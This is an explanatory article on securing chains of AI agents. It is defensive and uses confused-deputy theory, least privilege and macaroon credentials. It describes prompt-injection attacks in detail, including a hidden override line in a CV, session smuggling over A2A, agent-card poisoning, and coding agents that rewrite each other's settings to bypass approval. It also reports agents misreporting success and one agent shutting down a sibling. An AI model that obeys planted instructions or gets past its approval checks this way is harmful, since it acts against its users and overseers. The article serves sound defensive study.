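# Securing AI agents that call one another along unplanned pathways

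## What agents, call chains and least privilege are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. Agents can also pass work to other agents. An assistant asked to restock a shop may call a purchasing agent, which may call a supplier's agent, which may call a payment service, and quite possibly no person planned or reviewed that sequence beforehand. Securing such a system means making sure that the person who made the first request asked for whatever happens at the end of the chain, and had the authority to ask for it. Parts of the problem are new, but most of the vocabulary comes from research on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

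### Agents and the calls they make

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a search function or a program that sends email. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, in an agreed format, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a request. Because the harness carries out every action, such as opening a file or moving money, ordinary code can refuse a request before the action happens. A component outside the model that allows or refuses an action is called an enforcement point, and the harness is the most readily available one.

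An agent can call another agent as it would a tool. In the simplest arrangement, an agent starts a sub-agent. The harness opens a second loop with its own instructions and returns the sub-agent's answer to the first agent, much as it would return a search result. In a hand-off, the first agent passes the conversation to a second one and drops out. A remote agent runs on someone else's computers, often under another company's control, and the calling agent may find it only while the task is under way. The call chain is the sequence of agents and tools that a request passes through before it results in an action. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. Each link in the chain involves some delegation, in which one party gives another full or partial authority to act for it.

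Discussions of these chains constantly refer to two open standards. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which developers put their data behind MCP servers and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. A call is a short message. In the sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 version, the client asks a server to run a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". In that version, each request is sent without a standing session and carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway between client and server can read the name and apply a rule without parsing the rest. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

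The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses it. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes a client agent, which formulates a task, and a remote agent, which acts on it. Whoever runs the remote agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file listing what the agent can do, at a fixed web address. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, the client agent then fetches the cards of several remote agents, picks the best fit for the task, authenticates using the method named on its card, and starts sending messages. In the restocking example, A2A would carry the order to the supplier's agent, and MCP would link that agent to the supplier's stock database.

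*The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a chapter of an online book, describes remote agents as opaque because the client sees the skills advertised on an agent's card but never the instructions, model or tools behind them. The chapter also notes that one agent is often a client on one connection and a server on another, since an agent that coordinates specialists also takes requests from the application above it. Together, these facts mean that each agent in a long chain may see only its immediate neighbours, with nobody seeing the whole chain.

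In a conventional program, a programmer writes the calls in advance, so a reviewer with the source code can list every service the program could contact, including those in branches that rarely run. (Plug-ins and automatic look-ups make this list harder to produce, but somebody still wrote down when the look-up happens and what to do with the result.) An agent's developer specifies only which tools are available, and the model chooses among them at each step based on the text it has at that point. With ten agents and tools to choose from at each step, a chain of five calls can take 10⁵ = 100,000 forms, not counting differences in the arguments passed along it. If agents are found at run time, the number of options is no longer fixed at ten. Reviewing every path individually is unrealistic, so much of the discussion concerns the authority that each step carries.

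### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the software architect Norm Hardy, is the classic account of authority being misused as it passes between programs. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file named STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory no matter who ran it. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler passed it to the operating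 system. The operating system opened the file because the compiler's license covered SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component had broken a rule. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the customer used that right by typing the file's name. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks it into misusing. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was meant to write debugging output on the customer's authority and statistics under its own licence, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using for a given file. Security researchers call the licence's kind of authority ambient authority. A program has it because of the identity it runs under, rather than because someone granted it for the task, and it applies to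 every request the program makes.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but its programmers wrote the code before that directory name existed, and someone might have a good reason to send output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" and open a file under one chosen authority, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

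His remark about blame applies especially well to agents. The output code was correct when somebody wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the licence. Similarly, connecting an agent to one new tool can invalidate every earlier judgement about what that agent could safely read.

Hardy's own solution was to convey authority through capabilities. Many systems instead rely on access-control lists. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines an access-control list as a list of the principals with authority to use some object. (Its "principal" is any entity that can hold an authorisation, including a program, which is broader than the sense above.) The system checks whether the requester is on the list. A capability is an unforgeable token, which the survey calls a "ticket", that names an object and proves that whoever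 presents it may use that object. The system therefore checks only the token and doesn't need to look up who is asking.

Capabilities prevent the Tymshare trick because a capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The staff give the compiler a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX, and the customer supplies one for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer who cannot write to BILL cannot supply a capability for it, so the compiler needs no code to inspect file names.

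Capabilities leave some old problems unsolved. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Checking O'Hara's own access is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the rules for X, or change who may change them, and so on. This is nearly the same as asking about an agent's reach, meaning everything the agent can read, change or cause, directly or through others. They also note that it is hard to withdraw access while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose the data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the combined disadvantages than of the combined advantages. Agent builders will often have to mix the two, because the email, file and payment systems behind the tools already have account-based rules.

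### Least privilege, complete mediation and zero trust

Under least privilege, one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's survey, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Privileged programs also interact less, so unintended uses of privilege are rarer and there are fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Tymshare's compiler clearly violated the principle because it held a licence for a directory when it needed only one file.

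Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder say this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Both principles get harder to apply along a call chain. The job of an agent told to "sort out the restocking" takes shape only as the agent works, whereas a compiler's job is clear enough from the start. And by the fourth link, a request might have come from the user, one of the agents in between, or a web page that one of them read. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one, as most agent systems would, calls for a careful review.

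Zero trust applies much the same thinking to whole networks. Organisations used to guard the boundary of their network and trust whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the boundary could move about freely. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with the number SP 800-207, start from the assumption that an attacker is already inside. Their tenets ask an organisation to:

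- treat every data source and computing service as a resource that needs protection;
- secure all communication, wherever on the network it comes from;
- grant access to each resource separately, per session, with the least privilege the task needs;
- decide by a policy that takes account of current circumstances, such as the state of the requesting device and its recent behaviour;
- monitor its equipment, keep re-evaluating trust as work goes on, and use what it learns to improve the policy.

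A policy decision point makes each decision and a policy enforcement point carries it out. Rose and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a single checkpoint with an airport, where passengers pass through security once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its position in the flow of traffic, so in a call chain, a check between the user and the first agent cannot control the third agent's requests to the fourth.

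The tenets are also looser than their name suggests. Rose and colleagues call them an ideal goal and say the evaluation behind a transaction may have happened "sometime recently", which falls short of complete mediation. They add that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders such as customers or general internet users, a limit that a call chain soon reaches when it runs through several companies.

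### Prompt injection

In Hardy's compiler, the customer chose a file name, but fixed code decided what went into the file. A language model has no such fixed code between what it reads and what it requests next. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent then follows them.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the applicant has controlled the system without having access to it.

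David C's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent it by using parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's data apart so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the CV and any reply from another agent as one sequence of word fragments, and predicts the next fragment from that sequence. Nothing in this mechanism marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on.

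Developers can train a model to prioritise the real instructions, mark the untrusted parts of its input, or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that such techniques can make an attack harder. But they impose a distinction between instructions and untrusted text on a model that does not make it itself, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". A filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. He thinks it "very possible" that the problem will never be fully solved. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a proof, but anyone who finds it plausible has to design for successful injections. He advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

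If he is right, Hardy's remedy does less for agents than it did for the compiler. Capabilities solved the Tymshare problem because the compiler could be relied on to use each of its two capabilities for its intended purpose. An agent with two capabilities may use the wrong one after reading a hostile message. Capabilities therefore limit what a hijacked agent can access, but not how it uses the access it legitimately has. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads strangers' email would then have a stranger's privileges. This is safe, but it prevents much of what people want an email agent to do.

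Engineers and researchers disagree about what to build around such a component. Some would set authority outside the model, in credentials that narrow at each hand-off and soon expire. Some would judge each action in context as it happens, and others would limit the rate, depth and reach of calls across the whole network. They differ on four questions: whether the controls hold once an attacker has taken over an agent, whether anyone can state in advance the authority a task needs, whether limiting each agent limits the group, and who enforces the limits when the agents belong to different organisations.

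## How calls nobody planned become routes for an attack

When agents choose whom to call, a short list of permissions can allow a very large number of call chains. Suppose a company runs ten agents and lets each of them call any of the other nine. This makes 90 directed links, which a small team could review one by one. But an attack may travel along several links in a row, and there are far more possible routes than links.

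Take two of the ten, say an agent that reads incoming email and an agent that makes payments. A request can pass from the first to the second directly, or through some or all of the other eight agents in any order. If no agent appears twice, there are 8!/(8 − k)! routes with exactly k agents in between. Adding these up for k = 0 to 8 gives

1 + 8 + 56 + 336 + 1,680 + 6,720 + 20,160 + 40,320 + 40,320 = 109,601 routes.

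That count is for one pair of agents. Adding an eleventh agent would raise the number of links from 90 to 110, and the number of routes between that pair to 986,410.

It is still quick to compute whether any route exists. A program starts at the email agent, marks every agent it can call, then marks every agent that those can call, and stops when it finds no new ones. It examines each link at most once, so it could handle a network of thousands of agents. But where every agent may call every other, a route always exists, so the check doesn't help the reviewer. The hard part is working out what each route carries and with whose authority. The email agent's route to the payment agent is fairly safe if it can carry only an invoice number in a fixed format. If it can carry free text, a stranger's email may become instructions that the payment agent follows with the company's authority.

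Removing links between agents helps less than the drop in the number of links suggests. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts to specialists. If nine specialists are linked only to one orchestrator, there are just 18 one-way links and one route between any two specialists, but malicious text can still pass from one specialist to another if the orchestrator repeats it.

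Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that most security frameworks assume predictable control flow, clear trust boundaries and no memory between requests, and that none of these assumptions holds for groups of agents. They used generative AI to help build their threat catalogue, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of how often each threat occurs. The disclosures and experiments below show more concretely where such assumptions fail.

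### Agents that find one another at run time

ServiceNow sells organisations software for IT support and other internal work. Its Now Assist product lets AI agents find and call one another even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, found in 2025 that three defaults made this possible: the available language models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. He writes that many administrators don't know about the components that match agents.

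Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then filed a ticket with instructions hidden in the description, using an account that could not read other users' tickets. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the instructions led it to call the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

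The access-control list stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly. But Now Assist agents by default run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. Hardy's customer reached the billing file in much the same way, by supplying a name to a program with more authority. The mistaken assumption at ServiceNow was that somebody had chosen which agents should work together. A reviewer looking only at the ticket-reading agent would have found little to worry about, because its own tools could do little harm.

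ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025), which reported the findings that November, quotes him agreeing that it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Still, Costello and ServiceNow agree on what the software does and differ, at most, on whether those defaults are sensible. It is hard to see why an agent that summarises tickets should be able to enlist one that edits them unless somebody has asked for that.

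An agent that looks for help outside its own company must decide which agents to trust. An agent using A2A picks a remote agent by reading its Agent Card. LevelBlue, a security company, points out that the choosing agent is a language model judging candidates by what they claim about themselves, so a rogue agent can win tasks by exaggerating. A card can be dangerous even if its claims are accurate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes how a model that receives a card's text along with its other input may read part of the description as an instruction and send user data to an attacker.

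An agent with a genuine card can still act maliciously once a conversation begins. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack uses the longer exchanges that A2A allows, in which the remote agent can ask questions or add requirements before it answers. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that passed a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

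In both cases the research assistant also delivered the news summary. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only that summary, although the developer's view displayed every exchange. Unit 42 reports no flaw in A2A itself and says any protocol that keeps a history of the conversation could allow the same attack. The mistake is to assume that a call only gives the remote agent a job, when it also lets that agent send text to a model that has its own tools and its own user's authority.

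### Authority inherited down the chain

Ideally, an agent that starts a sub-agent would give it only the task, the information the task needs and a few suitable tools. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what sub-agents actually receive in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and compares it with two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero.

An OpenClaw sub-agent running as its own continuing session received the parent's full working context, including the chat history and tool configuration. The framework also merged in the parent's authentication profiles, which hold its credentials, as a fallback. By default, a sub-agent could use every tool except four that manage sessions, so even one created to tell jokes about history could use the command line, the file system, the web and any installed plug-ins.

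Cai and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent would follow a rule given only to the main agent. They told the main agent to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained a certain word. They then had it start a joke-telling sub-agent, which they told nothing about the rule. When a message to the sub-agent contained the word, the sub-agent read the file and reported its contents. The rule was harmless, but a planted instruction would have spread in the same way. If each new agent copies its parent's memory in full, one injection into the top agent reaches every agent below it.

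The copying also makes clean-up difficult. A child agent receives a copy of its parent's memory when it starts, and keeps it. If that copy contains planted text, later deleting the text from the parent's memory doesn't remove it from the child's. A user's later corrections to the parent don't reach the child either. A designer who expects the parent to supervise its children may not have noticed that they stop sharing what they know once the child starts.

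An agent could control its siblings as well as the agents it had started. In another test, the main agent started two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and one to track it every ten seconds. Given a plain-language instruction, the first shut down the second, although it was not the second agent's parent. An attacker could use the same gap to shut down a monitoring agent.

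Cai and colleagues ran these demonstrations in a container they controlled, where they had switched on command-line access and typed the hostile instructions themselves. The tests therefore establish that OpenClaw lacked certain checks, but they provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could get far enough to exploit this. The weaknesses did not depend on one model, since the team reproduced them with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. Hermes and Agent Zero did better on inheritance because their sub-agents start from a prompt written for the role. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the two frameworks having fewer features rather than to any enforced rule, and expect each added feature to need the same scrutiny.

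### Memory and files that carry messages

A rule that forbids one agent to call another has no effect if the first can write to a file that the second reads. Ten agents that share a writable folder effectively have all 90 possible one-way links, whichever calls are permitted. The file also keeps its contents after the conversation ends, so the agents don't need to run at the same time.

Many agents keep notes for later sessions in an ordinary text file, which the software loads when the agent starts. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes how such a file can become a channel for an attack. A user asked an orchestrator to restore its memory file from a backup that contained an instruction to delete another file, presented as routine clean-up. One sub-agent read the backup and reported its contents, including the instruction, but changed nothing. The orchestrator passed the contents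 to a second sub-agent, which the experimenters had set up to pursue the attacker's goal. The second sub-agent wrote the memory file, deleted the file named in the instruction and described the deletion as part of the documented procedure. In a second session, the user asked for a system clean-up, and the planted instruction was still in the memory file when the session ended.

This is one recorded run with a rigged sub-agent, so it gives no idea of how often such a thing would happen. The first, honest sub-agent is perhaps the more interesting one. By accurately reporting what it had read, it put the hostile instruction in front of the orchestrator, which then delivered it to an agent able to carry it out. (Some planted instructions go further and tell each agent to copy them into its next message, so that they spread without outside help.)

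A shared file can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. Cai and colleagues had a main agent check that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and record the result. Meanwhile, a sub-agent playing the role of a compromised agent overwrote the file with "COMPROMISED". The check was still recorded as successful, and the main agent was not alerted to the change. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of this danger when they advised against relying on the result of an earlier check. In an ordinary program, a developer would prevent it with a lock or a version number, but here the developer had assumed that agents working in the same place would see the same things.

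### One agent changing another's settings

Programmers often use two coding agents on the same project, for instance so one can check the other's work. Each agent keeps settings in the project folder or nearby, and these may control which commands it can run without the user's approval and which outside tools it connects to. Early versions of some agents could edit their own settings, so a successful prompt injection could turn off the approval requirement. Several vendors restricted such edits after researchers reported the problem.

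In September 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red) showed that the restriction left a gap. In his demonstration, planted text led GitHub Copilot to change the configuration of Anthropic's Claude Code. The next time the developer started Claude Code, it loaded the changed settings and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings. As Willison (2025) observed, locking an agent out of its own settings stops working when several agents share a system. Rehberger reported the demonstration to GitHub's owner, Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for immediate servicing but might look into improving the protections.

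Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that the gap was still open in a different pair of products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tested on Linux. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own settings but was willing to weaken the other's. Both tended to refuse when a single file revealed the whole scheme, but they complied when each saw only the part concerning the other agent. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that makes Codex's own configuration directory read-only. The project folder has to stay writable for Codex to do its job, however, and another agent's configuration looks like any other file in that folder.

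The designers had assumed that each agent could guard its own authority, and each agent did this fairly well on its own. Kaplan compares the weakness to an old attack on start-up scripts, in which an attacker changes a file that the computer loads automatically, then waits for somebody to load it with higher privileges. Both products let an organisation move sensitive settings to a place where the agents cannot override them, but neither does so by default, and an administrator has to do it separately for every agent. Kaplan had reported an earlier weakness to OpenAI, in which Codex rewrote its own settings. His account includes no reply from either company about the cross-agent version.

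Changing an agent's settings can also add links that did not exist at the system's last review. If a hijacked agent gives its neighbour a new tool or a new server to contact, the earlier calculation of which agents can reach which others is out of date.

All of these product cases are demonstrations by researchers. Unit 42 says it had not seen attackers use session smuggling, and AppOmni, Rehberger and Kaplan report no victims. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attack could look like permitted activity. In the ServiceNow case, for example, a log would show an administrator's agent updating a ticket that the administrator was allowed to update.

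### Hijacking the order of calls

The disclosures show that particular routes existed, but they don't give success rates. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) measured how often a single hostile file or web page could take over the sequence in which agents call one another. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. In AutoGen, they tried three ways of deciding which agent acts next. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a record of the task's progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

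The user made a harmless request, such as asking what a file or web page contained. The content imitated an error report and proposed a fix that required the code-running agent. The file-reading agent passed the fake report to the orchestrator, which treated it as a status report from one of its own specialists and called the code-running agent, as it would have for a real error. The attack code would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. To measure success safely, Triedman and colleagues altered the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead of running the attack.

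The table shows how often a hostile web page reached this stage. The page led the system to download another file, which contained the attack. Each combination of framework and model had 60 runs, with ten for each pairing of two request wordings and three styles of error report.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
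| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. The paper's headline result is that malicious pages succeeded 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. But its figures for the three AutoGen arrangements average between 67% and 77%, and the paper seems to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files. The figures for individual models are safer to use.

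Success rates varied widely for other kinds of input. With a malicious file already on the computer, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 87–97% of runs on AutoGen but only 8% on MetaGPT. When the text was in a screenshot, success rates on AutoGen ranged from 0% to 65%. With GPT-4o in every role, an attack on Crew AI that collected and sent out personal data succeeded in 37% of runs from a local file and 27% from the web. Triedman and colleagues suggest that these rates were lower because the attack required more steps.

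They also asked the systems directly to open the same kind of remote connection. GPT-4o never did and refused outright 72% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini complied in 6% of cases. Three injection templates from earlier research had almost no effect, succeeding 0–1% of the time. So models that turned down the request from their own user ran the code when it arrived through the system's internal traffic. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini models, which complied with the direct request 37% and 41% of the time.

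Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing data, such as the text of a web page, from metadata, the error messages and progress reports that agents use to coordinate. Earlier injections generally told a model to abandon its task, but the false error report offered a way to finish it, and an orchestrator is supposed to try another way when the first one fails. The report also appeared to come from a trusted agent by the time the orchestrator read it. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy because the file-reading agent passed on the attacker's request with the trust that the system gives that agent.

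One agent's refusal did not always stop an attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. Another system, asked about a harmless file, described it, then explored the folder and ran an attack file it found there. The same tendency to keep going makes these systems useful when something breaks, so a designer cannot just remove it.

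The study tried three injection templates, which is too few to establish that attacks on single agents fail in general. It also tested systems nearly as shipped, without added defences. But the gap for GPT-4o, between 0% on direct request and 58–90% through the web page, is too large for small differences in wording to explain.

### Tests since March 2025

Nobody seems to have rerun the same experiment with 2026 models, but several related studies bear on whether the explanation holds. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025) removed the hostile document and had one agent ask another to run a malicious command. Every model tested ran it, while still answering the original task correctly. That 100% result comes from one set-up and should not be taken as the rate for deployed systems, but it fits the idea that models are less careful with requests from other agents than with requests from people.

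Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared different ways into a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 variants each, on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among the models. Instructions in tool output, such as retrieved documents, succeeded 43% of the time, against 31% for those in messages between agents. Persuading the orchestrator to send work to the wrong agent worked in 32% of attempts, and getting an agent to request work outside the intended chain worked in 26%. On these figures, outside content is still the easiest way in, and unplanned calls matter more for where the attack can go next. The figures call for some caution because taking the highest of three models pushes them up. The paper also contains an arithmetic error, giving a total of 4.2% for the combined defences when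 its own table works out at about 3.2%.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest follow-up to Triedman and colleagues. It uses a much newer model, and its agents already had a strong defence called CaMeL, which divides each agent's work between two models. One writes a fixed plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted data. The other reads that data but has no tools. Text planted in a document therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

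Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three such agents, all using GPT-5.2, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace messaging service. An orchestrator got the records from a database agent, had them summarised and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. Neither the orchestrator nor the database agent changed its plan, but the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan.

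All three agents had worked as designed, and the applicants' data still left the company. The orchestrator had correctly marked the summary as untrusted, but the mark was lost in the hand-off. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system of this kind with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data fails to guarantee that only trusted instructions determine its calls. This is true even if each agent gives that guarantee by itself.

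Their broader measurements are less alarming. On a benchmark they built for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. An attacker who knows that free text loses its label at a hand-off could target that point, though, and might succeed more often. A version of CaMeL that passes untrusted data between agents in a separate channel lowered the rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

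## The view that authority should be set outside the model and shrink at each hand-off

The attacks described so far misuse authority that agents already have. ServiceNow's agents, for example, were already running with an administrator's permissions when they followed Costello's hidden instructions. One response is to accept that some injections will succeed and to leave a hijacked agent with very little authority to misuse.

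Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn this idea into a standard for judging systems. They assume that an attacker controls every word the model produces. A system passes if, even then, the agent cannot exceed the authority somebody explicitly gave it, a stolen credential is useless to anyone but its rightful holder, and every action leaves a record of who delegated it. Training a model to resist injection may help, but it doesn't count towards a pass. Ordinary code has to decide what to allow, because if the model decided, anyone who hijacked it could decide too.

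In *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock proposes to "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge", whereas much current work tries to make each access decision smarter. If an agent can only read two ledgers and post a total, nobody has to judge whether its request to email a stranger is reasonable, because it cannot email anyone.

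Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on these principles, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network service that Silverlock's design relies on. But most of the mechanisms are older than AI agents, and readers can assess their strengths and limits without trusting either company.

### Narrowing a credential with macaroons

Narrowing means passing on a credential with added restrictions that the receiver cannot remove. OpenClaw did the opposite when it merged a parent agent's credentials into its sub-agents.

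Suppose a purchasing agent can make payments through its company's payment service, and it wants a supplier's agent to collect one payment. The purchasing agent could make the request on the supplier's behalf, but it would then have to handle every such request. It could ask the payment service to issue a credential more limited than its own, which would take an extra call. Or it could make that limited credential itself, without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) showed an efficient way to do this last option. A macaroon is a credential, similar to the cookie that keeps a browser logged in to a website, with a list of restrictions attached.

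The method relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right string for a new message, or work back from a string to the key. The payment service keeps a secret key K and builds the first signature from it. Each later signature uses the previous one as its key:

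| Step | Added restriction | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service creates the macaroon | none | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| The service gives it to the assistant | payments of at most £500, until 17:00 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1) |
| The assistant gives it to the purchasing agent | only to Northgate Supplies, until 12:00 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2) |
| The purchasing agent gives it to the supplier's agent | payments of at most £180, until 10:15 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, restriction 3) |

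The supplier's agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions in readable form and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent asks for a payment, the service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request meets every restriction, so the agent can collect at most £180 at a time, for Northgate only, before 10:15. A macaroon's authority is the intersection of all its restrictions, and it expires at the earliest time any of them sets. Madden (2024) describes the same expiry rule for macaroons used with OAuth, a widely used family of access standards.

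Suppose an attacker takes over the supplier's agent and tries to remove the £180 limit. The attacker would have to present the first two restrictions with s₂, but the agent has only s₃, and getting s₂ from s₃ would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Computing s₂ from the start would require K, which never leaves the payment service. Changing "£180" to "£400" fails too, because the new signature would also require s₂. The attacker can add a restriction by using s₃ as the next key, but adding "at most £1,000" would not raise the limit, because the £180 restriction still applies. Birgisson and colleagues sketch why this is secure. López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) gives the formal treatment.

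This guarantee is strong, but a restriction binds only the agents that receive the restricted macaroon. The agent that added the restriction keeps the authority it had before. The purchasing agent still has s₂, so an attacker who hijacks it can send Northgate payments of up to £500 until noon. The attacker cannot pay anyone else, but the macaroon does not prove that Northgate delivered any goods.

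The service also checks restrictions one request at a time, so the supplier's agent could collect £180 twenty times unless the payment service keeps a running total or refuses to pay the same order twice. The intersection rule applies only within a single macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues note that whoever collects several macaroons gains the authority of each. An agent that takes part in many chains could therefore accumulate a lot of authority, even if everyone who gave it a credential was careful.

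Deployment brings further difficulties. Only the service that issued an HMAC-based macaroon can check it, because checking requires K and anyone with K can forge macaroons. The supplier's agent can't tell whether its macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it. Public-key signatures would solve this but cost more. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458, or about 160 times as long. (Either is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so the cost matters less for agents than it did for websites.)

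The service must also be able to interpret each restriction and refuse requests that carry one it cannot check. Old macaroons can become too powerful when the service changes. If a read-only storage service adds a delete operation, existing macaroons with no restriction on operations might permit deletion. Birgisson and colleagues suggest denying the new operation to all existing macaroons. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, since its code became unsafe when somebody else granted it a licence. Madden objects that macaroons also lack an agreed standard.

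### Exchanging tokens through a server

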